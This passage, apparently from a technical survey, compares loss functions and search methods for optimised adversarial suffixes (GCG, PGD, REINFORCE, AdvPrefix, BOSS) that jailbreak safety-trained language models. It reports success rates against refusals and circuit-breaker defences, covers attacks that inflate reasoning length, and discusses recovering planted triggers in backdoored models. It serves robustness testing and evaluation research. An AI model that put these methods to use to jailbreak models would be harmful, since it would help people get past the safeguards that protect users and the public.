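On Gemma-2, one chosen target cut the share of unfaithful answers from 68% to 35% but raised the share of refusals from 4% to 17%. GCG evidently forced the new openings less often, but when it succeeded, they led to much better answers. The gain on this model therefore came from a loss that fits the goal better, even though the new openings were harder for the search to produce.

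A suffix of 40 tokens lowered the final loss with both kinds of target. Success rates on the three newer models changed little with the usual target, staying between 10% and 17%, but rose to between 51% and 70% with one chosen target.

The same judge, a prompted Llama-3.1-70B, helped choose the targets and scored the final answers. This could favour the chosen targets, although Zhu and colleagues report similar relative improvements with three other judges.

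### Scoring the answers themselves

AdvPrefix still fixes its strings before the search begins. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler and colleagues, who also developed PGD, derive a loss from the answers that the model actually gives. They start from the expected score

J(x) = Σ p(y | x) R(y), summed over every possible answer y,

where R(y) is a judge's score between 0 and 1. If R(y) is 1 for a wholly French answer and 0 for any other, J is simply the probability of a wholly French answer. Minimising −J is then consistent by definition, as long as the judge is right.

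Nobody can add up all possible answers, but the average score of a few sampled answers is an estimate of J. GCG and PGD also need a gradient, and a sampled text does not change smoothly with the prompt. The solution is a standard identity from reinforcement learning, where it forms the basis of a 1992 algorithm called REINFORCE. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, so ∇p = p ∇log p, and therefore

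∇J(x) = Σ R(y) ∇p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x) R(y) ∇log p(y | x).

The last expression is an average over answers drawn from the model, so one can estimate it from samples. For each sampled answer, one computes the gradient of its log probability, exactly as for a target string, and multiplies that gradient by the judge's score. This does not require a gradient of the judge.

### Comparing each answer with the others

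An estimate from a few samples is noisy. If every sampled answer scores between 0.8 and 1, the estimate pushes all of them up, including the worst. The usual correction subtracts a baseline from each score. Geisler and colleagues use the average score of the other answers, which gives answer i among K answers the weight

wᵢ = R(yᵢ) − (average of R(yⱼ) over the other K − 1 answers),

and the loss

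L(x) = −Σ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | x).

This is the leave-one-out baseline. It does not bias the estimate if the answers are independent samples, because the average of ∇log p(y | x) over all answers is zero:

Σ p(y | x) ∇log p(y | x) = ∇ Σ p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

Suppose the model gives one French answer, which scores 1, and three English answers, which each score 0. The French answer gets a weight of 1 and each English answer gets a weight of −1/3. The search can lower the loss by making the French answer more probable or the English answers less probable.

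If all four answers had the same score, all the weights would be zero and the search would have no direction. Geisler and colleagues therefore add an imaginary fifth answer with a score of 0.1 to the comparison. When all four answers fail, each then gets a weight of −0.025, which pushes the search away from them, and when all four succeed, each gets +0.225.

The token-forcing loss, −log p(target | x), is the special case in which the only "sample" is always the target string, its score is always 1 and there is no baseline. Using it means assuming that the target string is a success and ignoring what the model would otherwise have written.

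### Four hand-picked answers

Independent samples are of little use at the start of an attack on a safety-trained model. If the model complies once in a thousand answers, four samples will include a success only 0.4% of the time. Geisler and colleagues therefore use up to four selected answers at each step:

- the usual target string, with the model's own continuation
- one random sample
- the greedy answer, which the model gives if it always picks the most probable token
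- the most probable successful answer seen so far, once there is one.

GCG otherwise works as before. The answers and their weights stay the same while it compares its 512 candidates, so for each candidate it only recomputes the probabilities of the existing answers instead of generating new ones. It leaves the random sample out of this comparison to reduce noise.

In one run on Llama 3 8B that the paper describes in detail, the judge accepted the random sample at step 7. The search then started to make that answer more likely, and at step 17 the greedy answer succeeded too. From then on, the original target string became less probable again. Under the token-forcing loss, this part of the run would have counted as a step backwards.

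The hand-picked answers make the loss practical but weaken its theoretical justification. They are not independent samples, and the baseline shifts whenever the answers change, so a lower loss at a later step does not necessarily mean a better prompt. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is not strictly consistent. They choose the final prompt using a modified score that includes a large penalty if the greedy answer fails.

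They also tested how much each kind of answer contributes on Llama 3. With the target string alone, GCG succeeded on 35% of requests. Adding the random sample gave 36%, and then extending the target string as well gave 34%. Success rose to 56% when they added the best successful answer so far, and to 73% when they added the greedy answer, which shows what the model currently does.

### Results on 200 requests

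The main experiment used the 200 standard requests in HarmBench. GCG ran for 500 steps with a 20-token suffix. PGD ran for 5,000 steps with 25 optimised tokens on each side of the request. The HarmBench judge then scored one greedily decoded answer of up to 512 tokens for each request.

| Model | GCG, token-forcing | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, token-forcing | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
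| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new loss did better in all ten comparisons. On Llama 3, it also reversed the ranking of the two searches. PGD led GCG by 22 points with the token-forcing loss, but GCG led by four points with the new one. GCG's lead amounts to eight requests out of 200, with only one trial per request, so it may be due to chance, but PGD's large lead had clearly disappeared. A researcher who compared the two searches only with the token-forcing loss would have concluded that PGD was much better on this model.

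PGD's improvement on Llama 3 is less robust than GCG's. When the same judge scored only the first 128 tokens of each answer, switching from the token-forcing loss to the new one lowered PGD's success rate from 55% to 48% but raised GCG's from 29% to 66%. PGD's gain on this model therefore depends on text after the first 128 tokens, which the attack did not score during the search.

### Proposing swaps and selecting them

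Geisler and colleagues also tried different losses for the two halves of a GCG step, proposing swaps and selecting one. On Llama 3, they proposed swaps in three ways: at random, using the gradient of the token-forcing loss, or using the gradient of the REINFORCE loss. They then used either loss to select a swap. They ran these tests on a subsample of 50 requests and published the results as a chart, so the table describes them in words.

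| Swaps proposed by | Selected by the token-forcing loss | Selected by the REINFORCE loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Worst result in this column | Far better than ordinary GCG |
| Gradient of the token-forcing loss | Ordinary GCG | Enough for a strong attack |
| Gradient of the REINFORCE loss | Better than ordinary GCG | The full method |

Random proposals did worst under either selection rule, so the gradient helps. But random proposals selected by the new loss beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. Ordinary GCG did worse, despite having better proposals, because it selected the wrong ones.

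Geisler and colleagues were surprised that the old gradient worked so well with the new selection rule. They suggest that 512 candidates drawn from the shortlists are varied enough to include good swaps, whichever loss produced the shortlists. The selection rule then matters more, because it determines which swap the search makes. With far fewer candidates, the loss used to produce the shortlists would probably matter more.

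Proposing candidates with the REINFORCE gradient and selecting among them by the token-forcing loss also beat ordinary GCG. This result is harder to interpret because every version that used the REINFORCE loss at any step also used it to choose which prompt from the run to return. Some of the gain may come from that final choice instead of from better proposals.

### Attacking a defended model

Circuit breakers are a defence that retrains a model to disrupt its own internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. On a version of Llama 3 8B with this defence, GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with the token-forcing loss and on 23% with the new loss.

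Geisler and colleagues then replaced the target string among the four answers with successful answers from their attack on the undefended Llama 3. Success rose to 50%, measured only on requests where the earlier attack had worked. If those requests were the 73% from the main experiment and the rest counted as failures, the rate over the full set would be about 37%.

They also combined the new loss with target strings from AdvPrefix:

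| Loss | Target string | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-forcing | Usual | 35% | 2% |
| Token-forcing | AdvPrefix | 70% | 14% |
| REINFORCE | Usual | 73% | 23% |
| REINFORCE | AdvPrefix | 81% | 48% |

On the undefended model, a better target string improved results almost as much as the REINFORCE loss, which suggests that the usual string was much of the problem there. On the defended model, neither change worked very well alone, but using both succeeded about twice as often as using REINFORCE with the usual string.

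Ordinary GCG had a success rate of 2% on the defended model, so a tester who tried nothing else could have thought the defence nearly perfect. The attack in the last row of the table used the same search and number of steps and had a success rate of 48%.

### The cost of sampling answers

The compute needed for each search step depends on the loss. On a single data-centre graphics card, a GCG step on Llama 3 took 1.3 seconds with the token-forcing loss. With the REINFORCE loss, it took between 2.6 seconds for short, harmless answers and 13.2 seconds for long, harmful ones. Most of the 13.2 seconds was spent computing the loss for the 512 candidates, because each answer can have up to 128 tokens, while the usual target string had 26. Generating the answers took 3.4 seconds and judging them took 0.6.

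In a comparison of running times, the new loss made an average step take 9.4 times as long for GCG and 33.3 times as long for PGD, whose ordinary steps are very fast.

Geisler and colleagues gave ordinary GCG 5,000 steps instead of 500 to check whether a longer run would make up for its weaker loss. Both attacks with the new loss still did better on Llama 3 at most running times, so their gain does not come only from spending more time on each request.

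AdvPrefix does its extra work before the search begins. In tests by Geisler and colleagues, choosing strings took about five minutes per request on two such cards, and each GCG step then used the ordinary loss.

### What the judge accepts

The REINFORCE loss is based on the judge's assessment of success, which may differ from the true goal. A search that tries many prompts can find answers that the judge wrongly accepts. The PGD experiments offer a way to check for this, because they used a smaller judge during the attack than in the final test. The table shows how often each judge accepted the first 128 tokens of the answers.

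| Model | Loss | Judge used during the attack | Judge used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | Token-forcing | 66% | 58% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | REINFORCE | 96% | 70% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | Token-forcing | 52% | 54% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | REINFORCE | 93% | 77% |

The two judges disagree much more about the answers found with the new loss, as we would expect if the search had partly overfitted to the judge it was using. Success still rose when measured by the independent judge, but by less than when measured by the attack's own judge.

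No such check exists for the GCG results, because the same HarmBench judge guided the search and scored the final answers. Zhu and colleagues found that this judge could accept an answer that consisted only of the target opening, as well as a sarcastic answer of no practical use. Accepting the target opening alone would inflate the results for the token-forcing loss, so it is hard to tell which way the judge's errors distort the comparison.

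Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problems in the randomly chosen successful answers they printed, but some of those answers look doubtful. In response to a request for help with downloading files illegally, the visible part of the answer contains advice to avoid copyrighted or illegal content. Several of the optimised suffixes contain words such as "sarcasm" or "parody", which may make a model write something that resembles compliance without being useful.

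### One answer or many

The right loss also depends on how many answers the person can draw. The REINFORCE experiments scored one greedy answer per request, but a deployed model may answer the same prompt thousands of times. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, argue that testing a single greedy answer makes models look safer than they are. If a prompt succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success in n independent answers is

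1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose one loss produces prompts that succeed 90% of the time on 40% of requests and never on the others, while another produces prompts that succeed 10% of the time on every request. With one answer per request, the first loss's prompts succeed on average 36% of the time and the second's 10%. With 50 answers per request, the first loss's prompts get at least one success on about 40% of requests and the second's on about 99%.

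Beyer and colleagues added repeated sampling to existing attacks, including GCG, without changing how the attacks optimise their prompts. At equal compute, this raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. They also found that many common optimisation strategies had little effect on how harmful the answers were. Much of the success of some attacks may therefore come from the number of answers tried.

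They then designed a loss for someone who can sample many answers. It ignores target strings and judges and maximises the entropy of the first token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability:

L(x) = Σ p(v | x) log p(v | x), summed over the allowed first tokens v.

The loss is −1.39 when four openings each have a probability of 0.25, and −0.17 when one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal resembles the second case, and lowering the loss makes other openings more likely. The results are inconsistent because many unusual openings lead to nonsense, and Beyer and colleagues present the loss only as a proof of concept. It can still be useful if a few successes among many failures are enough.

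### A loss that lengthens reasoning

GCG can also pursue goals that have nothing to do with compliance. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each extra token costs time and energy. Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, used GCG to find 10-token suffixes that make such models reason for longer. They minimised a weighted sum of three terms:

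L = L_target + 50 × L_branch + L_end.

L_target is a token-forcing loss with a long piece of reasoning as the target string. Si and colleagues obtained these texts, of up to 3,000 tokens, with prompts that they had optimised to produce long answers. Most tokens in a long text are easy to predict from the preceding words, so the term counts only the 1% that depend most on the question. (The published formula for choosing them has its sign reversed and would pick tokens that the question makes less likely.)

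L_branch rewards a high probability for five tokens that often begin a new line of reasoning. Words such as "Wait" are typical of this kind of token. L_end is the average probability, over the T positions of the target text, that the model would stop:

L_end = (1/T) Σ [p(end of reasoning) + p(end of answer)].

Si and colleagues tested the suffixes on two small reasoning models, using 50 questions from each of two sets of maths problems. The table gives average lengths in tokens under greedy decoding.

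| Model | Problems | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, with suffix | Correct, original | Correct, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 574 | 1,914 | 70% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distill-Llama-8B | ORCA | 344 | 1,575 | 82% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 169 | 1,531 | 82% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-7B | ORCA | 379 | 1,459 | 86% | 88% |

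Ten random tokens had much less effect. On GSM8K, they reduced the average length from 574 to 496 tokens for the Llama model and from 169 to 167 for the Qwen model.

The attack was also meant to leave the answers correct so that nobody would notice it, but no term in the loss rewards a correct answer. Accuracy held up anyway, and with the Llama model the number of correct answers on GSM8K rose from 35 to 46 out of 50. Longer reasoning may have helped, although the random suffix also raised the number, from 35 to 38.

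This loss is a proxy for length. It measures probabilities along a stored text, but the model may write something different and stop sooner. Even so, optimising it made the reasoning three to nine times as long. The main comparison is with random tokens and handwritten prompts, not with GCG under a plain token-forcing loss, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the two added terms.

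## How do the choice of loss and the choice of search affect each other?

A loss has to suit the search procedure as well as the goal, because the same loss can help one search much more than another. In tests by Geisler and colleagues on Llama 3 8B, the REINFORCE loss helped GCG so much more than PGD that it reversed their ranking.

### Faithful and informative losses

A consistent loss is faithful to the true goal, but the search also needs a loss that is informative, meaning that it shows which small changes to the prompt help even while every answer still fails. A pass/fail score is faithful but not informative, because it gives every failing answer the same score.

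Suppose a suffix works once in 1,000 answers and swapping one token would make it work twice in 1,000. Detecting this difference reliably by counting successes would take roughly 12,000 answers per suffix, or about 6 million for the 512 candidates in one GCG step. If the swap also doubles the probability of the target string, the token-forcing loss falls by 0.69, which one forward pass per candidate is enough to detect.

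Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar ran into this problem and describe it in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024). The competition had two kinds of task. In one, teams had to make a safety-trained Llama-2 model show a list of unwanted behaviours. In the other, the organisers had fine-tuned a model to output particular strings after secret trigger phrases, and teams had to recover the triggers.

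The team rejected the obvious loss for the first task, a classifier's label for the answer, because it was slow, provided no gradient and gave little indication of progress.

The team used target strings instead, and found that the more faithful ones were harder to search for. Long strings that restated the task made Llama-2 more likely to carry it out, but GCG had great difficulty getting the model to produce them unless the prompt also contained the string and an instruction to begin with it.

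The position of the optimised tokens matters too. When they came after the request, the target had to restate the request, as Zou and colleagues also found. Placing the tokens before the request removed this requirement, and the average search took 64 seconds instead of 154. These prompts worked on other requests 21% of the time, compared with 28% when the tokens came after the request, but each figure has a margin of error of eight percentage points.

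### Different shapes for the same goal

Some losses keep the same target string and differ only in how they score a prompt that has not fully succeeded. Take a target of three tokens, and write xᵢ for the negative log probability of token i given the prompt and the earlier target tokens. The token-forcing loss, also known as summed cross-entropy, is

L = x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

One variant, which PGD uses, gives the first token extra weight:

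L = 5x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

A margin loss compares each target token with its strongest rival. Write z for a token's logit, the score that the model gives it before softmax. The loss at each position is

max(0, z(rival) − z(target) + κ),

where κ is the lead that the target token must have. The total is the sum over positions. Since softmax divides both exponentiated scores by the same number, the difference between the logits equals log(p(rival)/p(target)). Researchers call this the Carlini-Wagner loss, after two authors who used it to attack image classifiers in 2017.

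Mellowmax comes from Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*. For n target tokens, it is

L = (1/ω) log[(1/n) Σ exp(ωxᵢ)].

The number ω controls how much the worst token dominates. If m is the largest of the xᵢ and W tokens share that value, then for large ω the other terms in the sum become negligible and

L ≈ (1/ω) log[(W/n) exp(ωm)] = m + (log W − log n)/ω.

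As ω grows, mellowmax approaches the loss of the least likely token. When ω is close to zero, it is close to the average token loss, which ranks suffixes in the same order as summed cross-entropy.

The table compares three invented suffixes. Where the target token has a probability of 0.95, the most likely other token has 0.03. Where the target has 0.60, the other token has 0.30, and where the target has 0.30, the other token has 0.60.

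| | Suffix C | Suffix D | Suffix E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the target tokens | 0.95, 0.95, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Chance of the whole target with random drawing | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| Whole target under greedy decoding? | No | Yes | No |
| Summed cross-entropy | 1.31 | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| First token weighted by 5 | 1.51 | 3.58 | 6.12 |
| Margin loss, κ = 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
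| Margin loss, κ = 5 | 8.78 | 12.92 | 8.78 |
| Mellowmax, ω = 1 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Which of these losses best matches this goal depends on how the software picks tokens. If it samples them at random, summed cross-entropy is exactly right, because it is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole target. Under greedy decoding, only D works, but summed cross-entropy gives it the worst score. Mellowmax and the margin loss with κ = 0 both rank D first.

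C and E score differently only because of the extra weight on the first token. The model produces the first two target tokens correctly after C, but gets the first one wrong after E. C is probably more useful if the target is an affirmative prefix and the goal is a compliant answer, but the two are equally bad if the goal is the exact string.

The shape also determines where the search directs its effort. The gradient of mellowmax multiplies each token's own gradient by

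exp(ωxᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ωxⱼ).

For suffix C, the third token gets 61% of the weight when ω is 1 and 99% when ω is 5, so GCG's shortlist would consist mostly of swaps that improve the loss on that token. If ω is too large, the search misses improvements on other tokens. The margin loss has a sharper cut-off, because a token contributes nothing to the loss or the gradient once it has the required lead.

### Choosing the margin to suit the search

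With κ = 5, the margin loss ranks D last again, because D's lead over each rival is only 0.69. This ranking can be reasonable for Soft-GCG, the method for which Cakar and colleagues used that value, because a suffix like D could easily fail after rounding. They combined the margin with a fivefold weight on the first token.

GCG scores real tokens throughout, so it doesn't need such a large reserve, though it may still need a small one. Straznickas and colleagues used GCG to produce every required string on their own system, but they scored 97% and 98% on the competition's leaderboards. They traced the difference to 16-bit arithmetic, whose tiny errors varied with the number of prompts processed at once. When two tokens are almost equally likely, such an error can change which one ranks higher.

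There is little direct evidence on how much a margin helps GCG-style searches. In the first version of Faster-GCG, from October 2024, Li and colleagues kept the search fixed and got success rates of 34% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 28% with cross-entropy. If this test used the paper's usual 100 requests, the gap is six requests, which could easily be chance.

### How much mellowmax helped

Straznickas and colleagues chose mellowmax because the competition used greedy decoding, where one unlikely token is enough to make the output diverge from the target. They reported a dramatic improvement. When a forum reader asked for data, the team ran a quick test with 80 target strings and four starting prompts for each, or 320 runs per loss, with at most 50 GCG steps per run.

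GCG produced the exact string in fewer than one run in eight with the ordinary loss (fewer than 40 successes) and in more than one in five with mellowmax (more than 64). This difference is too large to be due to chance alone.

However, the team had doubts about the setup. The organisers had trained the model to resist GCG with cross-entropy, so any unusual loss might have done better simply by being different. The task may also have been just hard enough to make an improvement look large. The 50-step limit also makes this a test of speed, since the team eventually produced all the strings. The team remembered clear gains on the safety-trained Llama-2 model, which had not been trained against GCG in the same way, but gave no figures.

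The same team cut the average time to produce a string from 120 seconds to 17 by tuning GCG's settings, so the loss was only part of their success. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, an open-source implementation of GCG, now offers mellowmax as an optional loss. Users can combine either loss with changes to the search, such as swapping several tokens at once.

### Losses on internal activations

Cakar and colleagues also tried losses based on the model's activations rather than its output. They used a refusal direction, the average activation of Llama-2 7B on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Earlier research had found that removing this direction from the activations largely stops the model from refusing.

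Write h(ℓ, p) for the activation at layer ℓ and token position p, and d for the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The projection

a(ℓ, p) = h(ℓ, p) · d

measures how strongly the direction is present. The narrowest loss, called Single, uses only layer 14 and the last position of the prompt:

L = a(14, last)².

The broadest, called All, is the average of a(ℓ, p)² over every layer and position. Layer covers all positions at layer 14, and Token covers all layers at the last position. These four losses square the projection, so they are lowest when it is zero, and −3 gives the same loss as +3. A fifth, Negative, uses the projection at layer 14 and the last position without squaring it, so it keeps falling as the activation moves further against the refusal direction.

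GCG ran for 200 steps with each loss to find one suffix for many requests. The next table gives success rates on new requests according to three judges: a check for stock refusal phrases, Meta's Llama Guard classifier and the HarmBench classifier.

| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG, token-forcing loss | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG, Single | 84% | 6% | 4% |
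| GCG, Negative | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| GCG, Layer | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| GCG, Token | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG, All | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed from the activations | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Cakar and colleagues conclude that suppressing refusal everywhere (All) works better than suppressing it at one layer and position (Single). All did beat Single by seven points on the check for refusal phrases. Single did slightly better on HarmBench, with 4% against 1%, but both rates are so low that they hardly support a ranking. The phrase check is also a weak guide here, because it counted 39% of the answers as successes when there was no attack, while the other two judges counted none.

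Even the result for refusal phrases has two possible explanations, as the researchers acknowledge. Refusal may be spread across many layers and positions, in which case All is the more faithful loss. Or All may give GCG a more useful gradient, in which case Single might match it in a longer run or with a different search. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it used only GCG with the activation losses. Soft-GCG, the paper's faster search, ran only with cross-entropy and the margin loss.

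Even a loss applied "everywhere" can't change all the activations it measures. Llama-2 processes tokens from left to right, so a suffix can't affect the activations at earlier tokens, and the loss terms for the original request are constants that don't affect the search. The losses also cover only the prompt, whereas removing the direction continues while the model generates its answer. This may partly explain why removing the direction reached 62% on HarmBench and no suffix exceeded 4%. GCG may also have left much of the projection in place after 200 steps.

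Straznickas and colleagues tried an activation loss in the competition, using the average activations on sample answers that showed the unwanted behaviour. They found it noisy. A new candidate prompt can change what the model writes, so the search may compare activations on different texts. A target string avoids this because the loss scores every candidate on the same text. The team still found activations useful for sorting finished answers by quality, which requires no search.

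### When a lower loss stops helping

Later results from Li and colleagues show that a low loss is more useful on some models than on others. Each row gives the average token-forcing loss and the success rate, which here is the average harmfulness score from two judges. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable prompts.

| Attack | Llama-2 7B: loss | Llama-2 7B: success | Gemma 3 4B: loss | Gemma 3 4B: success |
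|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 1.83 | 27.7% | 5.74 | 71.8% |
| GCG | 0.35 | 58.2% | 0.49 | 80.6% |
| Faster-GCG | 0.27 | 66.0% | 0.45 | 81.4% |
| Faster-GCG, 40 tokens | 0.17 | 71.4% | 0.35 | 84.2% |

On Llama-2, success rises steadily as the loss falls. On Gemma 3, AutoDAN succeeded about 72% of the time with a loss of 5.74, which means the target string had a probability of at most 0.3%, so most of its successful answers must have begun differently. GCG lowered the loss to 0.49, but its success rate was only nine percentage points higher. A better search for the target string therefore has limited value on a model that often complies without producing that string.

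The trigger task gave a clearer case, in which the prompts with the lowest loss were not the ones the organisers wanted. Teams could make the model output every planted string, but the organisers also scored how closely the prompts resembled the real triggers. Random text scored about 14% to 16% on this measure, and no team scored above 17%. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at a real trigger, it usually moved to a different prompt with a lower loss. In the smaller of the two final models, GCG stayed at only about a third of the triggers. A perfect search would therefore have returned the wrong prompt in most cases.

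### Suffixes that fit one model

A similar problem arises when somebody optimises a suffix on an open model, called the source, and uses it on a closed one. The loss measures the suffix's effect only on the source, so it falls whether the suffix exploits something many models share or a quirk of the source. Once the search has found most of what the models share, further reductions in the loss may come mainly from the quirks.

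The first version of Faster-GCG is consistent with this pattern. The stronger search raised success on the source model, Vicuna-13B, from 79% to 95%, but success on GPT-3.5 rose only from 42% to 45%, and on GPT-4 from 6% to 9%. All of these models are now old, and gains of three points are too small to be sure of.

Prompts can succeed more often on another model than on the source, though. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, prompts that GCG optimised on Llama-2 7B worked on 44% of requests with that model, 79% with Mistral 7B and 6% with Gemma 7B. Mistral was presumably easier to attack than Llama-2. A transfer rate therefore depends on both how well the target model resists attacks in general and how closely the prompt fits the source.

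### Many short searches or one long one

*Breadth Beats Depth* proposes a way to find prompts that work on more requests and more models. Its method, BOSS, divides 500 GCG steps among several runs. Ten runs of 30 steps each produce a first set of suffixes. BOSS then picks four of them and continues each for 50 steps, which brings the total to

10 × 30 + 4 × 50 = 500 steps.

Finally, it picks one suffix from the resulting 14. (The paper calls them suffixes, although its template puts them before the request.)

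A GCG run can do well or badly by chance, so starting several raises the odds that at least one does well. If each run has a 20% chance of finding a good region, ten runs have an 89% chance that at least one will. However, 30 steps may not be enough to show which runs are promising. The gains often peaked at around ten initial runs. Adding more leaves fewer steps for continuing the best ones.

BOSS also changes how suffixes are compared between runs. Within each run, GCG still minimises the average token-forcing loss over 20 training requests. A suffix can have a low average loss and still fail completely on one request. Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.0 on four requests and another has a loss of 1.0 on each. The first has a lower average loss (0.9 against 1.0) but a higher average over the harder half of the requests (1.6 against 1.0).

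BOSS keeps the suffixes that bring the most requests below a loss threshold. It ranks these by a weighted sum of the average loss over all requests and the average loss over the harder half. The extra weight on harder requests extends the idea behind mellowmax, which gives extra weight to the least likely token.

The table separates the stages at which BOSS uses this new score. Success rates are averages over three runs on 200 HarmBench requests, with Llama-2 7B as the source and seven other models as targets.

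| Search | Suffixes to continue chosen by | Final suffix chosen by | Success on the source | Average success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GCG run | – | – | 43.7% | 52.5% |
| Several short runs | New score | Average loss | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| Several short runs | Average loss | New score | 65.2% | 66.6% |
| Several short runs (BOSS) | New score | New score | 78.7% | 69.7% |

The methods in the second and fourth rows create their 14 suffixes in the same way. Changing only the rule for the final choice raised success by 24 points on the source model and 13 on the other models. Switching from one long run to several short ones, together with the new score for continuing them, accounts for the differences of 11 and 5 points between the first two rows. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing well among suffixes the search had already found. The table has no row for short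 runs with the average loss at both stages, so we can't tell from it how much breadth contributes on its own.

BOSS reduced the search time for GCG from 471 minutes to 195, even though both methods used 500 steps. The time may have fallen because the short runs worked on fewer requests at a time, or because several ran in parallel.

In the same experiment, one gain on the source model did not transfer to the others. GJO is a version of GCG with a looser requirement to match the target string. Adding short runs, and using the new score only to choose which ones to continue, raised GJO's success on Llama-2 from 64.3% to 76.8%. On the seven other models, its success averaged 58.8% before the change and 58.7% after it. On Gemma 7B, it fell from 13.2% to 4.7%. The paper reports averages of 59.1% and 64.1%, which do not match its individual results.

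With the complete BOSS method, GJO's success rate on Qwen2 7B rose from 80.2% to 88.5%. But the answers became less similar to the target responses that the search was meant to reproduce, with similarity falling from 69 to 62 on a 100-point scale.

BOSS also helped in a repeat with Yi-1.5-9B as the source, raising GCG's average transfer rate from 43.1% to 63.4%. But the table for this repeat has placeholders instead of standard deviations, so its figures deserve less confidence.

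### Which parts of the division survive

Anyone can compute the loss of a finished prompt without knowing how it was found, but the best loss can't be chosen before the search, because it depends on how the search works. The right margin for the loss depends on whether the search has to round its result, and a loss that works for a short search may, in a longer search, reward the quirks of one model.

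A run can also use different losses at different stages. The score used to pick the final prompt is computed for only a few candidates, so it can be slower and more faithful than the scores used at every step of the search. Generating 50 answers to each of BOSS's 20 training requests with all 14 suffixes would take 14,000 answers. In the earlier example, where a swap raised the success rate from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, a pass/fail score would need almost that many answers to evaluate a single candidate.

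## When no adversarial prompt is found, what has failed?

If a tester runs GCG against a safety-trained model and every suffix fails, there are three possible explanations. The model may be robust, so that no suffix of the permitted length would work. Working suffixes may exist but have a higher loss than the ones GCG returned, in which case the loss ranks failing suffixes above working ones. Or working suffixes may have a lower loss, but the search was too weak to find them.

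A single working prompt rules out the first explanation, and its loss distinguishes the other two. Here, x* is a prompt that works and x̂ is the failed prompt that the search returned.

| Observation | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| L(x*) > L(x̂) | The loss prefers a prompt that fails |
| L(x*) < L(x̂) | The search missed a better-scoring prompt |
| Nobody finds an x*, even with searches that reliably find planted solutions | Probably no such prompt exists |

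In the French example, if the search returns suffix A and the tester knows of suffix B, the token-forcing loss is at fault because it is lower for A than for B. If the search returned A under the exact loss, which is lower for B, the search would be at fault.

A tester can never confirm the last row of the table for prompts of normal length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a tester could try all of the roughly one billion two-token prompts, but not all the 20-token ones.

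### A test with a known solution

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) faced this problem before GCG existed, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They tried to make chat models produce toxic words by adding 30 tokens to the user's message, optimised with either GBDA or ARCA, which changes one token position at a time. With the tokens placed after the question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which has no safety training, but only 8% of the time on Vicuna. GBDA succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-2 and 1% on Vicuna.

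Vicuna's safety training might have made it robust, or the attacks might have been too weak to tell. To find out, Carlini and colleagues adapted an idea from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), which proposes testing an attack on cases known to have a solution. An attack that fails this test will probably make a defence look stronger than it is. The 2022 paper reports that its version of the test could have exposed weak evaluations of 11 of 13 image-classifier defences that other researchers later broke.

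Carlini and colleagues built their cases on GPT-2 by brute force:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack".
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it, either all possible ones or a random million, and record which token GPT-2 writes next each time.
3. Keep the text if the next token is nearly always the same but occasionally differs. After "Barack" it is almost always "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" it is likely to be a closing bracket.
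4. Make the rarest observed token the target.

The attack then has to find a sequence that produces this target. Carlini and colleagues chose cases where about one sequence in a million works, and let the attacker control 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. They also gave the attacks up to ten times as many tokens as the brute-force solution needed. The pass rates are averages over eight sets of cases.

| Tokens the attack controls | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
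|---|---|---|---|
| As many as brute force needed | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

The targets are harmless and GPT-2 has no safety training, so refusals cannot explain the failures. The loss is also an unlikely cause, because the only goal is to produce the target, so the search is the most likely cause.

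Brute force has a 100% success rate by construction, since it supplied the solutions. A fresh set of a million random sequences would include a solution about 63% of the time (1 − 0.999999^1,000,000). About 118,000 random tries would match ARCA's 11.1% success rate, so ARCA does better than random search only if it evaluates fewer candidates than that.

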